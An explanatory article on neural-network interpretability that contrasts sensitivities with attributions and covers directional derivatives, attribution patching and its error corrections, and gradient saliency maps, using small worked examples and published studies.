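# Directional Derivatives, Saliency Maps and Attribution: What Each Says About a Neural Network's Output, and When to Trust It

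## Two questions about an output: how it would change, and what it is made of

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it can take the brightness values of a photograph and return a score for each possible label. It computes these scores using weights, often many millions of them. Training sets the weights, not a programmer, so reading them does not explain why one photograph got a high score for "boat". Researchers have proposed quantities that relate a single output to its input. A *sensitivity* is how much the output changes for a small change in one input value. An *attribution* divides the output among the input values. Either can be shown as a heatmap over the photograph, and the two heatmaps look much alike, but they can rank the same pixels in opposite orders even when both calculations are correct.

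### From input to logit, and back

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes a deep network as a collection of neurons in successive layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input is its *activation*. A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 numbers, so it helps to think of its activation as a point in a space of 512 dimensions.

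The last layer produces a raw score for each class, called the *logit*. To get probabilities, the network exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results. Most of what follows concerns the logit of one class, written f(x), as in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). The choice between logit and probability matters because a pixel can raise every logit by the same amount, in which case each logit has a positive derivative with respect to that pixel but the probabilities don't change.

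A network small enough to work by hand has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one logit:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), f = 4h₁ + 5h₂.

At the input (3, 1) the two sums are 2 and −2. The activation is therefore (2, 0) and the logit is 8. The *gradient* is the list of partial derivatives of this logit, and the chain rule delivers it from the output end backwards. The logit changes by 4 per unit of h₁ and by 5 per unit of h₂, so (4, 5) is the gradient with respect to the activation. One layer further back, the first ReLU is passing its sum along and has slope 1, while the second is blocking and has slope 0, which wipes out everything that would have come back through it. What remains is 4 for x₁ and −4 for x₂. As a check, moving x₁ from 3 to 3.1 gives a logit of 4 × 2.1 = 8.4, a rise of 0.4 for a step of 0.1. (At a sum of exactly zero a ReLU has no derivative, and software fills in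 a value by convention.)

One backward pass gives the partial derivatives for all the inputs, however many there are. Nudging the inputs one at a time would take a separate run of the network for each, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) report in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that methods that alter the input piece by piece can take hours for a single image. The speed of computing gradients is one reason people have used them for purposes they do not suit.

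### One model, two rankings

The two questions can have different answers even in a model as simple as f = 2a + 0.1b. At a = 1 and b = 100, the output is 12.

| | a = 1 | b = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 2 | 0.1 |
| Output after raising this input by 1 | 14 | 12.1 |
| Contribution, measured from zero | 2 | 10 |
| Output after setting this input to 0 | 10 | 2 |

The two questions rank the inputs differently, and both rankings are correct. A one-unit increase in *a* raises the output twenty times as much as the same increase in *b*, so *a* is the better input to change if the goal is a higher output. But *b* supplied 10 of the current output of 12, so it accounts for more of that value.

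Once zero is fixed as the starting point, there is little choice about the contributions in the table. The term 2a does not involve b, so all of it goes to a, and likewise all of 0.1b goes to b. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves a general version. Suppose a method's contributions add up to the output's difference from its value at a baseline, features the model ignores get nothing, and the attribution of a sum of models is the sum of their attributions. On a linear model, such a method must give each feature its slope times its distance from the baseline. For a curved function there is also a remainder, which the paper bounds by the function's curvature. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along the straight line from baseline to input, is one way to handle slopes that change along that line.

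However, sensitivity depends on the unit chosen for the input, and contribution depends on the baseline. A sensitivity is in units of output per unit of input, while an attribution is in units of output alone. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks for climate science, makes this distinction. Suppose that b is a length in centimetres. Converting it to metres changes its value to 1 and its sensitivity to 10, which is now higher than the sensitivity of a, but its contribution stays at 10. This problem rarely arises with photographs, because pixels share one scale, but it does with a table whose columns are age and income. Moving the baseline from b = 0 to b = 90 does change the contribution of b, which drops from 10 to 1.

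Ancona and colleagues illustrate the reversal with money. Their model predicts capital after ten years from two investments as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. The next dollar should plainly go into the second. Yet of the final $115,000, the first investment accounts for $105,000 and the second for $10,000. (The paper prints the last figure as $1,000, but the stated total requires ten times that.)

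The climate study's own example is the nonlinear function sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) at (0, 0), where the output is 1. The derivative is 1 with respect to x₁ and 0 with respect to x₂, but the x₁ term contributes sin(0) = 0 to the output and the x₂ term contributes cos(0) = 1. The example credits x₂ with this 1 only because it divides up the whole output. A method that measured contributions against an all-zero baseline would credit x₂ with nothing, because the input and the baseline are the same point and there is no difference in output to divide.

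A reader who uses an attribution as a guide to changing the output may choose a change that has no effect. Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026), in *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, use the model x₁ − x₂ at the input (1, −1). The output is 2, and measured from zero each input contributes 1, the first as 1 × 1 and the second as (−1) × (−1). Moving in the direction of those contributions, (1, 1), means adding the same amount to both inputs, which leaves the output at 2 whatever the amount. The gradient is (1, −1), and moving in that direction raises the output as fast as possible. Hui and colleagues accept that the contributions are correct coordinate by coordinate, but object that a scientist who wants to influence the predicted outcome cannot use them, which seems fair.

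### Gradients as explanations, and the objection to them

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2010) was an early general description of the gradient as an explanation. For a classifier with two classes, its "explanation vector" is the gradient of the positive class's probability at the given input. The sign of each entry shows whether the probability rises or falls as that feature increases, and the absolute value shows how strongly. Some classifiers output only a label and have no gradient, so Baehrens and colleagues fitted a smooth approximation to them and differentiated that. They tested the method on the Iris data, which has four measurements for each of 150 flowers, and found different explanations for different species. A smaller petal area distinguishes a setosa from a versicolor, while a larger one distinguishes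 a virginica from a versicolor. An analysis of which features matter over the whole dataset would have combined these two explanations.

Their main application was drug discovery, where a chemist has a promising compound and must decide how to modify it. Choosing a modification is a question about change, so a gradient suits it. They also noted that the vector is zero wherever the probability is flat, a limitation that recurred in later work on images.

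The objection to sensitivity analysis came from people who wanted to know what an output is made of. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) gives the example of a linear classifier. Sensitivity analysis scores each pixel by its weight, squared or in absolute value, and ignores the pixel's brightness. Decomposition, which divides the output into contributions, uses both weight and brightness. A year later, Montavon and colleagues made the same point for networks in general. If the scores are squared derivatives, they add up to the squared length of the gradient, so they divide up the function's local *variation* rather than its value. On the model above, the scores would be 4 and 0.01, which sum to 4.01, and the output of 12 can't be recovered from them. For a network that detects cars, they wrote, sensitivity analysis concerns what would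 make the image more or less of a car, while decomposition concerns what makes it a car at all.

They considered the second question more basic. Ancona and colleagues tend to agree, saying that people usually want an explanation to give the marginal effect of a feature. The climate study calls the two questions equally valuable. The disagreement seems to reflect how each group intended to use the scores more than a dispute about facts.

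Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, had a rare chance to compare both families of method with a known answer. They trained a small ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic system of three equations, a quarter of a time unit ahead. Because they had the equations, they could compute the true system's sensitivities and attributions without using the network. They found that the two families answer different questions and are not rival approximations to one true explanation. The scores differed most sharply in sign, which a heatmap of absolute values discards. The network's sensitivities and attributions could also be furthest from the physical ones where its forecasts were best. The system has only three variables, while real weather models have millions of correlated inputs, so the results show what can happen but not how often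 it does.

### What people want the numbers for

The 2022 preprint of *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* judges attributions by whether they serve an end task. Two of its tasks are common, and the first is recourse, which means advising a person what to change to get a different decision. If the model above were a lender's score, an applicant would need the row of sensitivities and some idea of how hard it is to change each input by one unit. Telling the applicant that b supplied 10 of the 12 points would explain the score but would not help the applicant raise it.

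The other task is finding reliance on an irrelevant cue, such as a label that a hospital's scanner prints in the corner of its X-rays. Let b be the strength of that label. The score's sensitivity to b is 0.1, which is small next to 2, so someone who sorted inputs by sensitivity would pass over the label, although erasing it would lower the score from 12 to 2. The contribution is therefore the better guide for this X-ray. For an X-ray without the label, b and its contribution are both zero, and someone who looked only at contributions would conclude that the model ignores labels. The sensitivity is still 0.1, which shows that the score depends on the label. An auditor probably needs both measures, or needs to run the model with and without the label.

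Both questions come up in debugging. An engineer who asks why a network mistook a particular husky for a wolf wants to know which parts of the picture contributed to the score. To find out why a barely visible change to the picture flips the answer, the engineer would naturally look at the gradient. Ancona and colleagues name such adversarial perturbations as a practical application of the gradient. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, recommends input attribution for triage, debugging and initial auditing, but considers it insufficient on its own for explaining the internal computation.

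### The words

The literature uses its terms inconsistently, "saliency" most of all. Higgs and colleagues use it for the plain gradient, which they class as a sensitivity method. Taimeskhanov and Garreau report that in computer vision it is a common name for feature attributions, and *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) follows that usage when it counts integrated gradients as saliency maps. In at least one passage, Montavon and colleagues use it for the input value itself, which they multiply by a sensitivity to get a contribution.

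"Attribution" is also used inconsistently. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a "local attribution" and a contribution measured from a baseline a "global attribution". For Higgs and colleagues, a local explanation concerns one prediction and a global one concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) calls a linear model's coefficients its global attribution, but these are the model's partial derivatives, so they are local in Ancona and colleagues' sense. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) distinguishes gradients from contributions and states that plain gradients are unsuitable as attributions of individual effects.

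From here on, an *attribution* divides the output, or its difference from a reference output, into one contribution per feature. A *gradient saliency map* shows the magnitude of the output's partial derivative with respect to each pixel. A *pixel-level map* is any heatmap that gives each pixel a score.

"Sensitivity" has three meanings that a reader will certainly meet:

- The rate at which an output changes for a small change in an input or an activation. The plain word has only this meaning from here on.
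- An axiom for attribution methods, always "the Sensitivity axiom" below. Sarpong and Commey give it in two parts. If the input and the baseline differ in one feature only and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero contribution; and a feature on which the function does not depend must get zero. Taimeskhanov and Garreau use the name for the second part alone.
- In statistics and medicine, the share of real cases that a test detects. A test with a sensitivity of 90% flags 90 of every 100 people who have the disease. The name for this below is "true positive rate".

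The first two senses of "sensitivity" can conflict. Where an output has levelled off, its derivative with respect to a feature is zero, but the axiom still requires a nonzero score if that feature accounts for the output's entire rise from the baseline. The word also has rarer uses. Ancona and colleagues' "Sensitivity-n" test compares the summed contributions of n features with the effect of removing those features together, and *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) uses the word for how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly.

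## Directional derivatives in input space and in activation space

A partial derivative covers a change in one input while the others stay put. Most changes of interest move many numbers at once: a photograph gets brighter all over, or a layer's activation shifts in all 512 of its values. The *directional derivative* is the rate at which an output changes along such a combined movement. For a function f, a point x and a direction v, which is a list of numbers as long as x, it is the limit

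D_v f(x) = lim [f(x + tv) − f(x)] / t, as t goes to 0.

With v = (1, 0) this is the partial derivative with respect to the first of two inputs.

A differentiable function does not need a fresh limit for every direction. Differentiability at x means that a small step h changes f by ∇f(x) · h plus an error that shrinks faster than h does. Here ∇f(x) is the gradient, and the dot product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Now let h be tv and divide the change by t. The main term becomes ∇f(x) · v, the error term goes to 0, and so

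D_v f(x) = ∇f(x) · v.

The directional derivative is the dot product of the gradient and a unit direction, so it equals the gradient's length times the cosine of the angle between them. The output therefore rises fastest along the gradient, and its rate of change at right angles to the gradient is zero. With many inputs, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. For a photograph with 150,528 input values, the typical rate along a random direction is about 1/388 of the rate along the gradient. This helps explain why a score can change little under visible random noise but change sharply under a much fainter adversarial pattern.

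### A network with a flat top

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show most of what can go wrong:

p = ReLU(x + y), q = ReLU(x + y − 2), F = p − q.

The output depends only on the sum x + y. It is 0 when the sum is negative, equals the sum between 0 and 2, and stays at 2 above that, because p and q then rise equally.

| | At (0.5, 0.25) | At (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation (p, q) | (0.75, 0) | (3, 1) |
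| Output F | 0.75 | 2 |
| Gradient with respect to (x, y) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient with respect to (p, q) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |

At (0.5, 0.25), the directional derivative along (1, 1) is 2. Along (1, −1) it is 0, because moving in that direction doesn't change the sum. At (2, 1) it is 0 along every direction in input space because the output is saturated, meaning that it is flat there even though it depends on both inputs. Lowering x from 2 to 0 reduces the sum to 1 and the output from 2 to 1. The derivative predicts a change of −2 × 0 = 0, but the actual change is −1.

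### Choices hidden in the definition

Doubling v doubles the derivative. Some textbooks avoid this by first scaling v to length 1, so the rate along (1, 1) at the first point is √2 instead of 2. Either convention works, but readers need to know which one is used before they can compare the derivatives along two directions.

Scaling to length 1 also does not remove the dependence on units. For this reason, *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020), which describes a software package for sensitivity analysis, advises normalising the input variables first. The problem is worse for activations, because their units are an arbitrary result of training. If p is multiplied by ten and the last layer divides it by ten, the network's outputs stay the same, but their derivative with respect to that neuron drops from 1 to 0.1. A direction that runs from one observed activation to another avoids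 this problem, because the difference between the two also grows tenfold and its product with the derivative stays the same.

The choice of output matters too. Write z_k for the logit of class k and P_k for its probability. Then

D_v P_c = P_c × (D_v z_c − Σ P_k D_v z_k),

so the probability of class c rises only if its logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average of all the logits. It also rises very slowly once the network is nearly certain. With two classes and equal logits, a movement that raises the lead of class c at a rate of 1 raises its probability at a rate of 0.25. If the lead is already 6, the probability is 0.9975 and the same movement raises it at a rate of only 0.0025. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, discuss the pitfalls of such choices for experiments that copy activations from one run of a model into another. The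 online version of their guide reports that most effects of this copying add up roughly linearly in logits, while probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide the rest. A difference between two logits is often the best output to differentiate, since anything that raises both equally cancels.

F has a kink at (1, 1), where the sum is exactly 2 and the second neuron is about to switch on. Raising x from there leaves F at 2, a rate of 0, while lowering x lowers F by 1 per unit. Because these rates differ, the limit does not exist and no gradient can give both. *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (2020) reports that TensorFlow and PyTorch, two widely used systems, set the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0. At (1, 1), this removes q's contribution to the gradient but keeps p's, so the result is (1, 1). *Theory and Implementation of Complex-Valued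 Neural Networks* (2023) defines a rule that sets the slope to 1, which would make the gradient (0, 0).

Even with a fixed convention for ReLU's slope at 0, the derivative a program returns there can depend on how the function is written. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021) gives the expression ReLU(x) + s(ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) + x), which equals ReLU(x) because the bracket is 0 for every x. But at x = 0, a program that sets the slope of each ReLU to 0 returns s as the derivative, for any number s. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), a textbook, calls the probability of landing exactly on a kink practically null after a non-zero initialisation, though the 2021 paper records an exact zero at iteration 65 of one training run. For someone explaining a trained network, a kink *near* the input is the more common problem, because the derivative correctly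 predicts the change in output only up to that kink.

### Computing the derivative

Forward-mode differentiation carries the direction through the network along with the input. It replaces each number with a pair a + bε, where b is the rate of change and ε² counts as 0. *Theory and Implementation of Complex-Valued Neural Networks* works through x²y + y + 2 at (3, 4). Replacing 3 with 3 + ε gives 4(9 + 6ε) + 6 = 42 + 24ε, so the value is 42 and the derivative with respect to x is 24. In the small network at (0.5, 0.25), moving along (1, 1) turns the sum into 0.75 + 2ε. The first neuron passes this on and the second is off, so the output is 0.75 + 2ε, which matches the rate of 2 above.

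One forward pass of this kind gives the rate of change of every logit along one direction. A backward pass gives the gradient of one logit, and taking the dot product of that gradient with any direction gives the logit's rate of change along it, with almost no further computation. The backward pass is therefore more efficient for one class and a thousand directions, and the forward pass for one direction and a thousand classes.

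A finite difference checks both by running the network at x + tv and x − tv and dividing the difference in output by 2t. The step t must be small, but large enough to keep rounding error low. In the common 32-bit format, numbers near 10 are about a millionth apart, so a step that changes a logit of 10 by a millionth yields mostly rounding error, while a change of a thousandth is still accurate to about 0.1%. The check also reveals kinks. At (1, 1) along (1, 0) it gives 0.5, the average of the rates on the two sides, while PyTorch's convention gives 1. If the finite difference still differs from the gradient as t shrinks, and rounding error doesn't explain the gap, the input is probably at a kink.

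### Which activation directions the input can produce

A layer's activation has its own gradient, and directional derivatives taken there treat the layer's numbers as if someone could set them freely. Inputs do not have that freedom. Let a(x) be the activation and g the rest of the network, so that f(x) = g(a(x)). A small input step u moves the activation by Ju, where J, the Jacobian matrix, holds the partial derivative of each activation value with respect to each input. The chain rule gives

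D_u f(x) = ∇g(a) · (Ju).

Pizarroso and colleagues compute their sensitivities this way, multiplying such matrices from layer to layer. The activation directions that small input changes can produce are exactly those of the form Ju. They span at most as many dimensions as there are inputs, so if ten inputs feed a layer of 512 neurons, at least 502 dimensions are unreachable.

At (2, 1) both neurons of the small network are on and all four entries of J are 1. Any small input step changes p and q by the same amount, so the only reachable directions are multiples of (1, 1). The gradient with respect to (p, q) is (1, −1), which is at right angles to them, so the input gradient is zero. Raising p alone would still raise F at a rate of 1. The direction (1, 0) is the sum of a reachable part, (0.5, 0.5), which contributes nothing to that rate, and an unreachable part, (0.5, −0.5), which contributes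 all of it. At (0.5, 0.25), inputs can move p but not q, so the direction (1, 0) is reachable.

For every input, q is the larger of 0 and p − 2, so the activations all lie on one bent line in the plane. Raising only p by 1 from (3, 1) gives (4, 1), which is off that line, so no change to the input, however large, can produce it.

A language model's input is text, which can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Steering instead changes the model's activations by adding a fixed vector at every position. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that the resulting activation is almost surely one that no prompt can produce. This holds for random vectors and for the usual kind, the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts. An experimenter can construct a vector that forces a match at one position, but the activations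 will then almost surely differ at the next. The proof assumes a smooth activation function, such as GELU (a smooth variant of ReLU), and weights that were initialized randomly.

The theorem is limited because it covers only exact matches. Prompts are countable, so their activations occupy only countably many points in a continuous space, and a displaced point is very unlikely to land exactly on one of them. A prompt's activation could still be close enough to cause the same behaviour. Mishra and colleagues therefore also searched for matching prompts in three models, and the nearest activations they found were far from the steered ones. This is better evidence, though the search may have missed closer matches.

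An activation derivative still correctly describes how the later layers respond to small changes in the activations, and anyone who can edit activations can confirm it. But there may be no input that would have the same effect, which also matters for derivatives along concept vectors.

### Steps of finite size

Multiplying a derivative by a step gives a first-order estimate of the step's effect. For a smooth function, Taylor's theorem describes what the estimate leaves out. If the activation moves from a to a + δ,

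f(a + δ) − f(a) = ∇f(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where H is the Hessian matrix of second derivatives, which record how the gradient itself changes from place to place. The middle term measures curvature along the step and grows with the square of its length, and the remainder grows with the cube. For f = a² and a step from 1 to 2, the first-order estimate is 2, the curvature term adds 1, and the total is the true change of 3.

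Networks built purely from ReLUs, however, consist of linear pieces joined at kinks, so H is zero almost everywhere and all of the error comes from crossing a kink. On the way from (2, 1) to (0, 1), the small network's slope in x is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second. Computing H at the starting point would not reduce the error, because the curvature term there is also 0.

A gradient from the middle of the step is often better than one from its start. For a², the slope at 1.5 is 3, which gives the exact answer, and the midpoint gradient is exact for any quadratic function. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports this advantage for swapped activations, where midpoint gradients give estimates close to the real effect. On what the paper calls mirrored sets, the error of the starting-point estimate is, to leading order, −2 times the midpoint error. However, each swap has its own midpoint,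 so a single backward pass no longer provides the gradients for all swaps.

### Attribution patching

The largest tests of first-order estimates come from research into which internal components of a language model are responsible for a behaviour. The direct method is *activation patching*. An experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copies one component's activation from one run into the other, and measures the change in output. For example, both prompts say that John and Mary go to the store and one of them hands over a bag, but they differ in who gives it. The output is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

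Each swap needs its own run of the model, and the number of swaps grows quickly. *Attribution patching*, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced as a cheap substitute, estimates the effect of replacing an activation a by a′ as

(a′ − a) · ∇f(a).

This is the directional derivative along the difference between the two activations. Two forward passes and one backward pass supply the estimates for all components together. For every attention head at every position of a 100-word-piece prompt in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 48 layers, Nanda puts the saving at about 30,000 times. (An attention head is a component that copies information from one position in the text to another.)

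Nanda tried the method on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 Small. The estimates agreed well with real swaps for attention heads and most layer outputs, but poorly for the first layer of ordinary neurons and for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. His explanation is that a later layer rescales this total before using it, so a change is small only if it is small relative to the total, and swapping the whole stream is never a small change. He presented the method as a way to generate hypotheses for researchers to check by other means.

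*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) looked at connections between components and found only a weak relation between the estimated effects and those measured by swapping activations, with an R² of 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, so the estimates were on average about twice the real effects. The connection with the largest estimate shows why. As its activation moved gradually towards the other prompt's value, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, but the gradient at the start reflects only the initial rapid change. The method still found the relevant connections better than the slower automated circuit discovery, so inaccurate estimates can be good enough for deciding which connections to examine first.

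### Where the estimates fail

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, tested attribution patching as a search tool on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted how many runs it would take to find the components with the largest real effects by checking components in order of their estimates. Attribution patching beat every alternative they tried except their own improved version of it. It did only somewhat worse on two unrelated passages of text than on carefully matched prompts. They evaluated only the order of the estimates and offer no evidence that the sizes are right. This is reasonable for a search, because a component with an inflated estimate is ruled out once someone makes the real swap, although a component with a tiny estimate may never get checked.

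Kramár and colleagues found two causes of such misses. One is saturation inside the attention heads. A head computes a score for each earlier position and turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, just as a network turns logits into probabilities. If a position has a weight of 0.001, the slope of that weight with respect to its score is also about 0.001. Suppose the other prompt's activation raises the score by 6.9. The first-order estimate is that the weight rises by 0.007, but it actually rises to about 0.5. They propose recomputing the weights exactly and using gradients only for what comes after them. For all the heads together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

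The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. A 10% error that changes the indirect effect to −9.9 reduces the total to 0.1. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through one layer, and average the absolute values. Among neurons, the three worst misses that this fixed had direct effects of 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times the total effect. The first two fit this explanation. The third neuron has no direct effect to cancel, so its miss must have a different cause, perhaps cancellation between two indirect routes.

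In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace the error to the network after the swapped component. The curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction. Zhang and Wang instead compute the second-order term ½ δᵀHδ for the full network, which takes one additional backward pass. If the step is too long for one correction, they split it into smaller steps and correct each one.

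Their error measure takes the five components with the largest real effects and expresses the average error as a percentage of the range of real effects. Over 14 combinations of model and task, the uncorrected error ran from 7.41% to 68.65%. These are six of them:

| Model and task | Uncorrected estimate | One correction | Five smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
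| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Gemma-2-2B, comparing numbers | 7.41% | 0.62% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Pythia-410M, recalling a fact | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% |

On the Pythia name task, a single correction more than doubled the error, because the step was so long that the neglected remainder outweighed the curvature term. On factual recall, nothing helped much. For a smooth function, summing slopes over ever finer steps must converge on the real effect, so errors of half the range after five steps suggest that the function bends very sharply somewhere on the path, or that something other than curvature is causing error. According to the paper's text, one correction removes 72 to 90% of the error on attention heads, but in its main table only one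 of the 14 combinations improves that much. The table omits the method of Kramár and colleagues because that method works on different units, so it does not show which fix is better.

Zhang and Wang also propose using the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the estimate as a warning sign. In Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of those whose error exceeded half of the real effect. But this flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flags were correct. In GPT-2, the ratio flagged one head that ranked 7th by real effect but 27th by estimate, and the correction moved it up to 12th. The ratio is a useful filter, but a low ratio does not guarantee that the estimate is accurate.

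*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares estimated effects with those of real swaps in models that control robots from camera images and spoken or written commands. In one model, π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from zero. For changes to direction words, the estimate predicted the largest positive effect of any kind of change, but the real effect was negative. The paper compares effects layer by layer, and Kramár and colleagues had already doubted the method for large components such as whole layers. That may partly explain the failure, but it can't be the full explanation if the paper is right that reliability differs from model to model.

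Real swaps are not a perfect standard either. Nanda describes heads in GPT-2 Small that take over when another head stops working. Replacing a head with such a backup can have little effect even if that head normally performs the task, so a gradient may reveal its importance when a swap does not.

### Combining derivatives over a dataset

A derivative applies at a single input, but people often want to know how a variable affects the output in general. Pizarroso and colleagues compute the derivative at every input in a dataset and summarise the results by their mean, standard deviation and mean square. The mean keeps the sign, but positive and negative derivatives cancel. For f = x² at −2, −1, 1 and 2, the derivatives are −4, −2, 2 and 4. Their mean is 0, even though f depends only on x. The mean square is 10, and its root, 3.16, is a fair summary of how strongly f responds to x but doesn't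 show the direction.

*Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (2023) therefore treats an input as unrelated to the output only if both the mean and the standard deviation are near zero. This prevents mistakes caused by cancellation, but not those caused by saturation. In a dataset of (2, 1), (3, 1) and (2, 2), the small network's derivative with respect to x is 0 at every point, so all three summaries are 0 too. Yet lowering x from 2 to 0 at (2, 1) halves the output.

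A network can closely match a function's values without closely matching its slopes. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 1. Higgs and colleagues saw the same problem in their Lorenz-63 network. Pizarroso and colleagues also write that any network that predicts accurately enough will have the same derivatives, however it was trained, but this is not true in general.

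In attribution patching, Kramár and colleagues choose to take absolute values on each prompt before averaging, so that a component's opposite effects on different prompts don't cancel. Averaging also dilutes accidental cancellations within single prompts, because these depend on the particular prompt pair. It does not remove errors that recur across prompts. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, and that a component's error tended to have the same sign from prompt to prompt.

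But researchers can measure an error that repeats and correct for it. Zhang and colleagues make real swaps on some prompts, record each component's average error, and subtract it on later prompts. On factual recall, this cut the error of the averages by 75 to 79%, and they project that it will save as much computing time as it takes within a few thousand prompts. Within a single prompt, they make a sample of real swaps and shift all the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the error by 17 to 26% compared with spending the same computing time on real swaps of the components with the largest estimates.

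### When the derivative is trustworthy

In a ReLU network, the first-order estimate is exact as long as no neuron switches on or off during the step. From (0.5, 0.25), x can rise by 1.25 or fall by 0.75 before a neuron switches. In a smooth network, if the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance along the path, the error is at most ½L|δ|², where |δ| is the length of the step. Halving the step halves the estimate and divides this bound by four, so a nonzero derivative is reliable for small enough steps. A theorem about how well gradients detect small effects is based on this result. If the derivative is zero, we can't infer the effect of any larger step from it.

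Nobody knows L for a large model, so the practical test is to run the network with half the intended change and again with the full change. This shows whether the output changes in proportion and whether the derivative gave the right size and sign. With millions of components, this is feasible only for the few with the largest estimates. For the rest, Kramár and colleagues swap random subsets of components together and use the results to calculate a statistical upper limit on any single effect that the search has missed.

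The direction needs as much care as the step. Its length should come from something observed, such as the difference between two activations. Otherwise, the size of the derivative depends partly on an arbitrary choice of units. If the conclusion is about inputs, the direction also has to be one that inputs can produce. At (2, 1), raising p by 1 while keeping q fixed raises F by exactly the predicted 1, so the estimate passes the practical test even though no input would have this effect.

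## Gradient saliency maps: one derivative per pixel

An experimenter can set each pixel of a photograph to any brightness, so derivatives with respect to pixels avoid the problem of directions that no input can produce. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned these derivatives into a picture. Their method takes the logit of one class and computes its gradient w at the image with a single backward pass. For a greyscale image, the map's value at row i and column j is

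M_ij = |w_ij|.

Each number in the gradient is the directional derivative along one axis of input space, and each axis corresponds to one colour value of one pixel. A colour image has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so each pixel has three derivatives. The map shows whichever of the three is largest in absolute value.

Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model, where the size of a weight shows how much a pixel matters, and treated the network as approximately linear near the image. They also described the bright pixels as those where the smallest change affects the score the most. Both descriptions concern how the score changes when a pixel changes, but later accounts are often less precise. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, write that the method scales each derivative by the input's value, which the original does not do. *Towards Unified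 Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes input gradients as quantifying each feature's contribution to the output. They don't do this for the model 2a + 0.1b. At a = 1 and b = 100, b contributes 10 of the 12 points, but its derivative is only 0.1, compared with 2 for a.

### What the display discards

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and two neighbouring pixels have derivatives of +5 and −5. They look equally bright in the map. Brightening both by 0.01 changes the logit by 0.05 − 0.05 = 0 to first order, while brightening the first and darkening the second by the same amount raises it by 0.1. If both derivatives were +5, the map would look the same, but brightening both pixels by 0.01 would raise the logit by 0.1.

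The signed gradient g gives the first-order effect of any small change h to a region, as the sum of g_i h_i over its pixels. The absolute values |g_i| give only an upper limit on this effect, equal to ε times their sum if no pixel changes by more than ε. To raise the logit by that much, every pixel must change by ε in the direction of its derivative's sign. In a region of 1,000 pixels with derivatives of ±5 in random order, such a change with ε = 0.01 would raise the logit by 50 to first order. Brightening the whole region by 0.01 would typically change the logit by only about 1.6, up or down.

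Taking the maximum over colours loses more information. A pixel with derivatives of 5, 5 and 5 gets the same value as one with 5, −5 and 0, but raising all three colours equally changes the logit at a rate of 15 for the first pixel and 0 for the second.

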